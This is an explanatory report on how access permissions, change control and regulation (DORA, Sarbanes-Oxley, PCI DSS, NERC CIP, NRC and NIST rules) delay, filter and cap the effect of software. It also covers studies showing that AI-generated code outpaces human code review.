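# Access permissions, change control and legacy systems as limits on what software can do

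## What stands between finished code and a running system?

Access and change controls are the rules and technical barriers that determine who may alter an organisation's working computer systems, and how. They protect the production system, the live system that customers, citizens or machines depend on, as opposed to the copies engineers use for testing. Putting a new version of software or configuration into production is called deployment. Whoever deploys must hold a credential, such as a password, key, token or certificate, that proves to the system what they are allowed to do. Under separation of duties, the person who writes a change may not also approve or deploy it alone. Change control is the procedure by which staff request, assess, approve, test, deploy and record each change. Much of this vocabulary comes from the IT Infrastructure Library (ITIL), a set of guidelines that many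 large organisations follow.

Code does nothing until it runs, and *Speeding Up Software Delivery With Effective Change Management* (Bass and Haskins-Hafer, 2018) notes that software has value only once its intended users have it. If even excellent code has little effect until an institution lets it run, then institutions limit software leverage, meaning how much effect a given piece of code can have in the world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI affects the world through deployment and diffusion (the spread of a technology through organisations and society), and that each stage has speed limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they add that many of these limits lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving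 its own design. Critics, including the blogger Scott Alexander, dispute this argument, as does *AI is not normal technology*, which appeared a year after the essay.

How far the claim holds depends on how the controls work, and that is easiest to see in a single change.

### One change at a large bank

Suppose a bank wants to charge business customers 0.2 per cent, up to €30, on transfers to accounts outside the euro area. A programmer has correctly written the rule in about forty lines of code in the payments system. The steps needed to put it into operation, as described here, are drawn from accounts by banks and regulators, though not every bank takes all of them or follows this order. *System Change Governance*, part of the rulebook of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), lists much the same steps, so they are not peculiar to one country.

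Before the new lines join the bank's shared code, a colleague reads them and may send them back over a rounding error or just a confusing name. The change waits until both programmers agree. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, recommends this kind of peer review because it can satisfy separation of duties. The review also leaves a record for auditors, who, Bass and Haskins-Hafer note, have traditionally relied on reviews, approvals and separated duties as proof that a release matches what management expected. Forty lines take minutes to read, so if the step takes days, most of that time is usually spent waiting for someone who knows the payments code and is free to review it.

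Automated tests also run, and a failing test can block the change without anyone's decision. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, reviewed over a million changes that a sample of firms made to production systems in 2019. All the firms used unit tests, which try one component alone, integration tests, which try components together, and regression tests, which check that a change has not broken what used to work. They also still relied heavily on manual testing, which slows this step. Realistic testing requires a realistic copy of the production system. The *Advisory on IT Change Management Best Practices* (2023), which the Association of Banks in Singapore drew up with DBS, UBS, HSBC and others, recommends a test environment close to production in its configuration, capacity and connected systems. For the fee rule, that means copies of the ledger,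 the exchange-rate feed and the program that prints statements. One of these may be a legacy system, an old system still in use whose language, hardware or design is outdated and costly to change. Testers then have more to check, because it is harder to predict what the new code will affect. They can hold the change for as long as something looks wrong.

So far the team has applied the rule only to copies. To take it further, the team files a change request, or change ticket, which is a formal proposal to alter a system. In *SENTRY*, Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure at Royal Bank of Canada from the inside. A request there contains a description, an implementation plan, a test plan and a plan for backing out. At the company studied in *Change management* (2016), routine changes were approved in advance and made at set intervals, while planned ones went through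 the full procedure. A fee rule that nobody has deployed before is not routine. The ticketing tool may reject a form with an empty mandatory field, but most of the effort at this step goes into working out which other systems the change affects and agreeing a date with the teams that own them.

The request then needs a risk rating. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at ING, a Dutch multinational bank with over 15,000 engineers. A program scores the change from 0 to 100 on the likelihood of failure (how many services it touches, how complex the deployment is, what incidents came before) and on the damage a failure would do. A score of 60 or more counts as high. Royal Bank of Canada relied on a questionnaire filled in by the person requesting the change, which gives anyone who knows the scoring a chance to shape the answers. A wrong rating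 matters because it influences how closely approvers examine the fee rule, although the rating alone does not stop it. Arulpragasam and colleagues report that the questionnaire caught only about a fifth of the changes that went on to cause major incidents. They were building its replacement and had a reason to look for its faults, but the figure comes from the bank's own records.

The request then goes to people who can refuse it. At ING, the product owner responsible for the payments product must approve the change and accept its quality and risks, and the bank cancels any change without that approval. At least two independent reviewers must also agree, which banks call the four-eye principle, and every approval decision involves a human. Banks usually also send changes they consider high in risk or impact to a change advisory board, which meets to approve or reject proposed changes. Its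 members assess the planned downtime and the systems upstream and downstream. The FCA found that these boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and that in some firms the board rejected none during 2019. It suggested that many boards coordinate changes more than they inspect them.

Reviewing a change request does not take long. At Royal Bank of Canada, about four approvers look at each request and a review lasts ten minutes on average, so even if each approver spends ten minutes, a change gets only forty minutes of attention. ING closed 175,000 change tickets in one year, or about 480 a day, which leaves little time to discuss each one. The delay at this step is more likely to come from waiting for the next meeting, and ABS suggests that institutions with many requests hold their meetings more often.

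An approved change waits for its deployment window, the agreed hours in which staff may put it into production. ABS advises banks to keep these windows away from critical business periods and peak processing times. Many banks also declare freeze periods, for instance around the end of the financial year, when deployments need more senior approval. Most firms in the FCA's review changed their core systems between once a month and once a quarter, and deployments often required weekend work. This may well be the longest wait for the fee rule, since if the team misses a window in March, the next could come in June.

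On the Saturday night, an operations engineer deploys the rule, using a credential that the programmer lacks. The engineer can stop if the ticket shows no approval or if the files differ from the ones the reviewers saw. The work may take an hour. Wolters Kluwer (2024), a company that sells software to auditors, describes an automated variant in which a second person gives approval inside a deployment tool and the tool then moves the code into production. This is faster, but the risk now lies in who controls access to the tool.

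Staff then watch the system, checking a few real transfers and comparing the fees that come in with the fees they expected. A cautious bank starts with a canary deployment, sending perhaps a tenth of the transfers through the new version and raising the share as confidence grows, so this step can take days. The engineers on duty can still stop the change by ordering a rollback, which returns the system to its earlier version. A rollback is quick with a good plan, but it does not by itself refund customers who paid a wrong fee overnight. ING's procedure ends with a closure code, which records whether the change was successful, successful with problems, failed or cancelled.

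Most board members of the firms in the FCA's review said it takes six to twelve months to approve an idea, build it and deploy it. This figure covers both writing the code and everything that follows, so it does not show how much of the time the controls take up.

An organisation can put an emergency change live under an abbreviated procedure when it judges waiting more dangerous than haste. Such a change is typically a patch, which repairs a flaw in existing software, when attackers already know of the flaw. The fee rule does not qualify as an emergency change. Even for emergency changes, ABS expects adequate tests and an appropriate approver, and it advises banks not to classify major migrations as emergencies.

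### Why a perfect program still needs a credential

Until that Saturday night, the people involved had been asking whether the fee rule would work and whether it would break anything. When a command to install new software arrives, the production server checks which account sent it and whether that account may install software there, but not whether the rule is correct. It would accept a version that charges every customer €3,000 if the command came with a valid credential, and without one it would refuse even a flawless version of the forty-line rule.

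Good code therefore helps only indirectly, by persuading the people who hold credentials to use them. (A program good enough to find a hole in the server's check, or to steal a credential, is another matter, but then it is getting round the check and no longer passing it.)

Credentials also limit what the fee rule can do once it is live. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task needs. The account that runs the fee rule can therefore read transfer amounts and post fees to the ledger, but it cannot open the loan book or change a customer's address, regardless of the code's quality.

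Credentials and change control are separate mechanisms, and an organisation has to link them deliberately. *Achieving and Managing Availability SLAs with ITIL Driven Processes* (2017) describes a company that reviewed change requests daily and ensured that engineers and database administrators with production permissions made only formally approved changes. The permissions were technical controls, but the restriction to approved changes seems to have been at least partly a rule for staff. If it is only a rule, an administrator can make an unapproved change and the database will accept it. An automated tool of the kind Wolters Kluwer describes can narrow this gap if the tool alone holds the production credential and uses it only after an approval.

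### Delay, filter and ceiling

To say that controls "limit" software can mean several things, and the claim about software leverage comes out differently depending on which is meant.

A delay postpones a change's effect. If the fee rule misses its window, customers start paying in June instead of March, and by the following year the difference is no longer noticeable. Most of what happened to the rule above was delay. An organisation can shorten delays by automating tests or meeting more often, and software that helps with testing and paperwork could shorten them further.

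A filter, such as a product owner who refuses a change or a test that fails, blocks some changes permanently. Its effect on leverage depends on what it selects for. If it selects for quality, better code gets through more often, and excellent code might hardly be affected. If it selects for authority, or for what the bank's management happens to want, excellence does not help. The advisory boards' high approval rate suggests a weak filter, but it counts only the changes that reached a board. Engineers may have dropped or repaired others because they expected a refusal.

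A ceiling limits the effect any change can have. Suppose the ledger is a separate system and rejects any single fee above €100. Then even the worst version of the fee rule can do no more than €100 of damage per transfer, and even the best can collect no more than that. The ceiling holds only while whoever deploys the change cannot also change the ceiling. If the same team can edit the ledger's limit, the limit only delays a larger fee until a second change raises it. The firmest ceilings may be physical. Operational technology, the computers that run equipment such as turbines, valves and signals, often works alongside mechanical devices. A spring-loaded relief valve, for example, opens at its set pressure whatever the computer commands. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks, is a filter rather than a ceiling because its purpose is to keep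 outside code from arriving at all.

A single control can both delay changes and block them. A change advisory board, for example, delays every change it reviews and rejects a few. When a change is only useful before a certain time, a long enough delay has the same effect as a rejection, as when a security patch is installed after the attack it would have prevented.

The same control can also affect an employee and an intruder differently. The programmer with the fee rule has to satisfy the reviewers, file a ticket, get the board's approval and wait for the window, and would risk dismissal by skipping these steps. An intruder who has stolen the operations engineer's credential files no ticket, so the board never hears of the change and can't delay or reject it. How far the intruder gets depends on technical controls: whether the stolen credential works from an unfamiliar machine, whether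 the deployment tool requires a second person's approval, and what the account has permission to do. The ledger's €100 limit applies to both, unless the stolen credential also gives access to the ledger. When the bank discovers the intrusion, its own patch has to go through testing and approval, even if in the shortened form, before it can fix the vulnerability.

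## What must banks, power companies and governments do before changing a live system?

The bank's fee rule went through many steps before it reached customers, but the law required only some of them. The rest were the bank's own habits, which its managers could drop next month. A legal duty lasts until a legislature or regulator changes it, which often takes years. How firmly access and change controls limit software therefore depends partly on which of them the law requires, and that differs between a bank, a power company and a government department.

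### Banks and card payments

In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. (It is usually abbreviated to DORA, but is unrelated to the software delivery research programme of that name.) The act requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their computer systems in a controlled manner. The European Commission added a technical standard in 2024. Article 17 of that standard, reproduced in Springlex's *ICT change management* (2024), lists what a firm's change procedure must contain. The article covers changes to software, hardware and security settings, however small, including the forty lines of the fee rule.

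Under Article 17 the bank must check that the fee rule meets its security requirements and work out whether the rule affects any existing protection. It must test the rule in a controlled way and document the purpose, scope, timetable and expected outcome. It must also make someone responsible for aborting the change or recovering from it if it fails. The function that approves the change must be independent of the functions that request and implement it. This legally required separation of duties differs slightly from the four-eye principle that ING follows, because the article sets no number of approvers and requires independence between functions, which two programmers on the same team may not have.

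Article 17 sets no deadline for deciding on a change. It allows emergency changes if the firm has safeguards for them and afterwards documents, re-evaluates, assesses and approves them. In an emergency, approval may therefore come after the new code is already running, too late to keep a bad patch out of the live system, though the firm can still roll it back.

Some firms have heavier duties and others lighter ones. Central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller in financial trades, must test their systems under simulated stress after significant changes, and so must central securities depositories, which record who owns which securities. Certain smaller firms instead follow Article 38, reproduced in Advisera's *ICT project and change management*, which still requires a procedure for recording every change. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a correction to the standard in May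 2025 altered the article on incident management, not the one on changes. National supervisors enforce these rules and can order a firm to stop a practice. Each member state sets its own penalties.

American law applies to the same code less directly. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the management of a listed company to assess every year whether its internal controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. The section does not mention software, but it affects the fee rule because the rule posts amounts to the ledger. If anyone could alter the rule unnoticed, neither management nor the auditor could trust the totals. Auditors therefore commonly test who can change such programs and whether changes were approved, and companies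 keep tickets and test results to show them.

Section 404 lets the company decide who approves a change and how quickly. If the company's controls are so weak that a material error in the accounts could plausibly go undetected, it must disclose a "material weakness" to investors. The section does not cover programs that do not affect the financial statements.

US bank supervisors' guidelines on protecting customer information require a bank to consider dual control, segregation of duties and procedures that keep system changes consistent with its security programme. The bank must adopt those that suit its circumstances. Examiners also use a handbook by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which describes change management at length. The handbook creates no legal duty by itself, but a bank that departs from it can expect to explain why.

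Any bank or shop that handles card payments must also meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the card companies impose by contract through the banks that process merchants' payments. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, is more specific about changes than either Article 17 or section 404. The organisation must record the reason for each change and its effect on security, get documented approval from authorised parties, test that the change has not weakened security, and have a way to return to a secure state. It must also install patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month of their release. A merchant that fails to comply may face charges from its bank and, in the worst case, lose the ability to take cards.

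### The electricity grid

Power companies in the United States must follow rules that read more like engineering specifications. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, which become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC, its regional bodies and FERC can enforce the standards, and federal law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, before adjustment for inflation.

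The cybersecurity standards carry the prefix CIP, for critical infrastructure protection. They sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact, by how much harm the grid would suffer if someone compromised them. The rules on patches and configuration changes apply only to high- and medium-impact systems.

CIP-005 governs access over networks. A company must set up an electronic perimeter around its important systems, allow through only the traffic it has recorded a reason for, and block everything else by default. Anyone who connects from outside must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity with more than a password.

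The version of NERC's CIP-010 now in force requires companies to authorise and document any change that departs from a baseline, which is a record of each system's operating system, installed software, open network ports and patches. FERC approved its successor, *CIP-010-5*, in March 2026. The new version drops the baseline and instead requires a company to authorise any change that alters the behaviour of a technical security control, such as malware protection or password rules. The company itself defines which changes do so.

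NERC lists installing or updating software among the changes that may need authorisation, so most new code probably still will. But both versions of CIP-010 are meant to prevent and detect unauthorised changes that could expose the grid to attack, not to check in general whether a program does its job well. Under CIP-010-5, a power company might reasonably conclude that forty correct lines that alter a calculation need no authorisation if they affect no security control.

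For high-impact systems, the company must also test a change first, either in a test environment that closely resembles production or in production itself in a way that minimises harm. It must record the results and any differences between the test environment and the real system. It may skip the prior test only in a "CIP Exceptional Circumstance", NERC's term for events such as a natural disaster or a serious equipment failure. CIP-010-5 contains no similar exception to the authorisation requirement, whereas Article 17 expressly lets European banks approve an emergency change afterwards.

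Before installing software, the company must confirm who supplied it and that nobody has tampered with it, provided the supplier offers a way to check. Every 35 days it must look for unauthorised changes on high-impact systems and investigate any it finds. It keeps the evidence for three years.

CIP-010-5 does not require a committee or specify the rank of the person who authorises a change. A record that allows another system to make changes automatically counts as evidence of authorisation, so one human decision can cover every change that system later makes.

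NERC's *CIP-007-6* sets power companies a firm deadline for deciding how to handle a security patch, but installation may come much later. At least once every 35 days, a company must assess which newly released patches apply to its systems. Within 35 days of finishing that assessment, it must either install them or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way. A patch released the day after one assessment could therefore wait about 70 days before the company has to install it or write a plan. The company chooses the dates in the plan, and its CIP Senior Manager, who is one of its own executives, or a delegate can approve an extension. Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026), a February presentation by the regional body for Texas, still took companies through this version of the standard.

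Its replacement is one of eleven revised standards that FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved. Virtualisation means running several software-made computers on one physical machine. These computers can move between servers, so a fixed baseline describes them poorly. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), the order took effect on 26 May 2026, and the revised standards become binding in 2028. Companies may adopt them early at six, twelve or eighteen months after the order took effect, so the first can switch in November 2026.

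The same order changes how companies deal with legacy systems. Some control devices are too old or too simple to do what the standards require, and in 2008 FERC created technical feasibility exceptions so that companies would not have to scrap them early. A company has to apply for an exception, justify it, offer other protection and plan for when it will no longer need the exception. NERC wanted to replace these exceptions with the phrase "per system capability", under which a company that can demonstrate a device's limits chooses an equally effective alternative without needing permission. FERC accepted the phrase but worried that it would no longer know how companies used it. It told NERC to write criteria, make companies report their use of the exception and send FERC an annual summary.

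Rules for low-impact systems, by contrast, are getting stricter. In a separate order the same day, FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, a standard that adds controls on these systems, including authentication of remote users. The concern was that an attacker might strike many of them at once.

### Nuclear plants

A separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, section 73.54 of its regulations, covers the computers that protect a nuclear plant. The operator must provide "high assurance" that the systems behind safety, security and emergency preparedness are adequately protected against cyber attack. It must also write a cybersecurity plan and get the NRC's approval for it. The official online text, eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, was current to July 2026 and shows no amendment since 2015.

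The operator must evaluate every later modification to a protected system before making it, to ensure that the protection still holds, but the rule does not require the NRC to approve each one. The operator keeps the detailed procedures, which NRC staff inspect periodically. It must also keep its records until the NRC terminates the licence, which may be decades later, and superseded portions of them for at least three years. Section 73.54 has no deadline for individual changes and no shortened procedure for urgent ones. An operator that breaks the rule may receive a notice of violation, a fine or an order.

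These duties may soon loosen. In March 2026 the NRC issued a licensing framework for new kinds of reactor. Plants licensed under it can choose a different cyber rule, eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, which requires "reasonable assurance" and scales the programme to the possible consequences of an attack. Three months later NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing prescriptive security rules for existing and future plants with performance-based criteria. The proposal covers cybersecurity, among other subjects, and a draft revision of the reactor cybersecurity guide appeared alongside it in NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026).

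The proposal follows an executive order of May 2025 that told the NRC to cut unnecessary burdens. The NRC expects the package to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, but that figure also includes changes to drug testing and physical security, so it doesn't show how much cyber controls cost. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued in its announcement that the existing rules reflect past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim is to save reactor owners money and that plants would become easier to attack, though its objections mostly concern physical assault. The comment period closed on 27 July 2026.

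### US federal agencies

Before a US federal agency puts a new information system into operation, a senior official must accept the risk of running it, a decision called an authorisation to operate. The official considers a security plan, an assessment of the system's controls and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them, and can refuse. The decision covers the whole system, unlike a bank product owner's approval of a single change to the payments system.

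The controls come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For systems of moderate or high impact, the agency must decide which types of change need control, review each proposed change for its effect on security and privacy, approve or reject it, test it, and keep records for a period the agency chooses. The catalogue also requires least privilege and separation of duties for these systems. For low-impact systems, the agency must still analyse the effect of changes and restrict who can make them, but it does not need to carry out the full review.

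NIST comes closer than the other rule-makers to requiring a change advisory board. Its control on configuration changes calls for the agency to have a body or other "element" that oversees changes and meets at set intervals or under set conditions. NIST gives change advisory boards as an example, but the agency decides what form the element takes and how often it meets.

A significant change to a system can require a new authorisation. Rewriting an old benefits system, for example, may require a new security plan and assessment, even if the new code is much better. An agency that neglects the controls faces criticism from its inspector general rather than a fine, but the authorising official can withdraw the authorisation, and then the system has to stop operating.

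| Rule | Who approves a change | Evidence | Deadline | Emergency changes | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Resilience Act, Article 17 | A function independent of those requesting and implementing it | Purpose, scope, timetable, expected outcome, fall-back plan | None | Approval may follow deployment | National penalties, supervisors' orders |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | The company decides | Support for management's yearly assessment | Yearly assessment | The company decides | Disclosure of a material weakness |
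| Card industry standard | Authorised parties | Reason, security impact, approval, tests | One month for critical patches | Left to the organisation's procedures | Charges, loss of card payments |
| Grid: CIP-007 and CIP-010 | The company, at any rank | Authorisations, test results, patch plans, for three years | Patches: 35 days to assess, 35 more to install or plan | Prior test not needed in exceptional circumstances | Fines of up to $1 million a day before inflation |
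| Nuclear: section 73.54 | The NRC approves the plan, the operator evaluates each change | Records until the licence ends | None for a single change | No separate procedure | Notices of violation, fines, orders |
| US federal: SP 800-53 and authorisation | An official authorises the system, the agency approves changes | Decisions and records, for a period the agency chooses | Set by the agency | Set by the agency | Loss of authorisation to operate |

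### Which controls are only habit?

Article 17 does not require a change advisory board, a risk score out of 100, a quarterly deployment window or a freeze at the end of the financial year, all of which held up the fee rule. An EU bank could probably comply by having an independent colleague approve the rule in a deployment tool the day it was finished, after automated tests, with a written record and a rollback ready. Customers would then start paying the fee in March, so the wait until June would be the bank's choice.

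The legal minimum also leaves open whether a person or a program approves a change. ING involves a human in every approval decision, but Article 17 refers only to independent functions. A bank that let a program approve low-risk changes would have to persuade its supervisor that the program was independent of the team whose changes it approved, and the bank's management would remain responsible for the result. For the grid, CIP-010-5 partly settles this by accepting standing authorisations for automated systems. NERC designed its revisions with virtualisation in mind, but the wording is general enough to cover automation that uses AI.

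Habits can change much faster than these rules. NERC submitted its revised standards in July 2024, FERC approved them in March 2026, and they will become binding only in 2028. A bank's management can abolish its advisory board on its own authority, and might well do so, since the FCA found that such boards rarely refused anything. If software becomes good enough at writing or checking code that a weekly meeting looks wasteful, companies could drop the meeting years before the law changes.

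Most of the recent revisions to the law were made for reasons other than AI. FERC revised its rules because of virtualisation and coordinated attacks, and the NRC revised its rules because of regulatory burden. NIST has responded to AI more directly. In August 2025 it proposed sets of controls from its catalogue, adapted to AI systems, including AI agents that act on their own. These would guide agencies in applying the existing controls to AI, and the authorising official would still decide whether to authorise a system.

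An organisation can turn a habit into a duty by writing it down, which makes the habit harder to drop. The NERC standards require a company to implement its own documented processes, so if those documents provide for a weekly board, the company should rewrite them before it cancels the meeting. A nuclear operator has made commitments in a plan that the NRC approved. An auditor working under section 404 tests the controls that the company claims to rely on, and a company that removes one halfway through the year has to show what replaced it. Management can still simplify its procedures, but someone has to design the replacement, document it and defend it to an outsider.

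## How much do review and approval slow down good code?

A bank could legally drop many of the steps that delayed the fee rule. How much time this would save depends on how long those steps take compared with writing the code.

Let p be the share of the time from idea to live use that goes into writing code. Suppose that writing becomes s times faster and everything else takes as long as before. If the old total is 1, the new total is (1 − p) + p/s, so the whole process becomes

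1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967.

If writing code takes 30 per cent of the time and becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes 1/0.73, or 1.37, times faster. If code appears instantly, the process becomes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times faster. A nine-month project, the middle of the range that board members gave the FCA, would still take 6.3 months with instant code.

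The 30 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose the fee rule took sixty working days to get from idea to customers, and two of those days were spent writing the code. Then p is 1/30, and instant code would make the process only 1.03 times faster. For a large new program where writing takes nine months out of ten, instant code would make it ten times faster. The same controls therefore slow a small change to an existing system far more, in proportion, than a big new program. Review and approval take up only part of the remaining time, since someone also has to decide what the fee should be and explain it to customers.

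### Many changes can wait at once

The formula describes one change from start to finish. It can't be used to work out how many changes a bank completes in a year, because many changes can wait at the same time. A bank with a deployment window one night in June can put five or five hundred changes into production. A ten-week wait for the window delays each change but doesn't reduce the number the bank completes.

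A reviewer can read only one change at a time, so reviewers' hours limit how many changes a team can finish. Suppose a team's reviewers can clear 100 changes a week, and its programmers start using AI and go from submitting 100 a week to 200. The backlog then grows by 100 changes a week. After ten weeks, 1,000 changes are waiting, and a change that joins the end of the queue will wait ten weeks. After a year, the backlog is 5,200 changes and the wait is a year. The team still finishes 100 changes a week, as it did before its programmers used AI.

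Delays start before reviewers are overloaded, because changes arrive irregularly and some take longer to read than others. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and reading times, the average change spends 1/(capacity − arrivals) weeks in review. If reviewers can handle 100 changes a week and 80 arrive, that is a twentieth of a week, or about two working hours. With 95 arrivals it is a full working day, and with 99 it is a week. A modest increase in code can therefore greatly slow down a team that was keeping up.

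The team could deal with the queue in several ways. It could let 60 per cent of the 200 weekly changes through without human review, leaving only 80 a week to review. Reviewers could also spend half as long on each change. Or they could take the most valuable changes first, so that the best 100 of the 200 go live each week and the others wait indefinitely. The queue would then hardly delay the best code, provided that reviewers can tell which changes matter before reading them.

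Formal approval at a bank seems to take little staff time. Royal Bank of Canada's approvers spend at most forty minutes on a ticket on average. At forty minutes each, ING's 175,000 yearly tickets would take about 117,000 hours, or roughly seventy people working full time. That is a tiny fraction of ING's engineers, so the bank could staff twice as many approvals without much trouble. Code review takes far more labour. In a survey of developers at a large software company, described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), the median respondent reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week. Approval boards and deployment windows therefore mainly delay changes, while code review can also limit how many get through.

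### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where this kind of queue formed, a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. A pull request is a package of changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the shared code. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

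The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers adopted the AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each person's output after adoption with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

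AI's share of the increase is less certain. The main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Two other methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. These methods attribute any speed-up shared by all developers to the passage of time rather than to AI, so they probably understate an effect that grows with use.

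Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, and approved most of the extra ones without comment.

The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Since the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that no human reviewed must have grown roughly ninefold.

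Delays followed the same course. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took longer and longer during 2025, eventually reaching at least 66 hours from first edit to merging, before this figure fell in early 2026. But among pull requests that received written comments from a human, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The company had shortened the average wait by sending fewer changes through careful review, which had not become faster.

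AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to get from their first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers took longer over them.

The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because a lenient reviewer merges more and because many faults never lead anyone to undo a change. (Whether approval catches faults is a separate question.)

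In the queue example, output stays at 100 changes a week because every change needs a reviewer. This company doubled its output because it dropped that requirement. Review limited its output for a while, but its managers could change that limit. The researchers had no release records, so they could not tell whether customers got twice as many improvements. They also consider the company close to a best case because it had unlimited tools and enthusiastic management.

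### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software all the way to the point where users can install it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and combined its public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. They compared the two groups' output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

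The study's main measure of coding activity is the commit, a saved bundle of related edits. Adopting tools that complete code as the programmer types raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding AI agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases (packaged versions for users to install).

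The table shows output at each stage as a multiple of what it would have been without AI. The last column is calculated from the paper's model.

| Stage | Autocomplete only | All three kinds of tool | Model: unlimited lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 | 17.3 | Unlimited |
| Files | 1.51 | 3.9 | 1.59 |
| Commits | 1.36 | 2.8 | 1.32 |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 2.5 | 1.20 |
| Projects | 1.14 | 1.5 | 1.14 |
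| Releases | 1.10 | 1.3 | 1.09 |

In the model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. How much of a gain at one stage carries over to the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. A value this far below 1 means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort, so it helps little unless people also put in more work.

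They also estimate that the previous stage's output has a weight of 0.75 and human effort a weight of 0.25. If output at one stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage then grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

As A grows without limit, the first term disappears and the result approaches 1.59. Applying the formula again at each later stage gives the last column. If AI only wrote lines of code, even an unlimited supply of them would raise releases by about 9 per cent. The 1/(1 − p) limit for instant code is the special case of this model in which the elasticity is one half. The economist Charles Jones derived the same expression for automating part of an economy.

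The model is rough because it fits two numbers to the autocomplete results and assumes they are the same at every stage. Newer tools, the agents that work alongside programmers, increased files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts, probably because they help with later stages as well as with writing code. The limit on releases should therefore rise as AI does more of the work that comes after coding.

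The 30 per cent figure for releases is also uncertain. People who adopted Claude Code published 29 per cent more releases, but the estimates for the two other agents that work alongside programmers were close to zero. Developers may also adopt tools just as they enter a busy period. To test for this, the researchers looked at people who started using Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that their commits rose by 23 per cent. That is far less than the 180 per cent figure, but it suggests that some of the measured gain might not come from AI.

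Approval cannot explain the whole gap between commits and releases. Many public projects have a single owner who can publish a release without asking anyone, but who still has to test the program, decide whether it is finished and write the instructions. The gap might be wider at a bank, which has to do all of this and get approval too, but the study cannot show this because it excludes companies' internal software.

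Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. Downloads of new apps did not rise in Google's stores for Android apps and Chrome browser extensions either. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps. In either case, faster review would not have helped, because these apps had already reached the public.

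### Are reviewers keeping up elsewhere?

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers about code review and then, in July and August 2026, collected 2,590 survey responses at a company where AI tools were widely available. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-written code, 56 per cent said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22 per cent said it had become easier. In the same group, 60 per cent said they saw overly large changes more often, and 13 per cent said they saw them less often. Nearly half said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to.

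Part of the extra work came from authors who did not understand their own changes. About half of respondents said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while a quarter said this happened less often. When an author can't explain a change, the reviewer has to work out what the code is for as well as whether it works, and so spends the time that the author saved.

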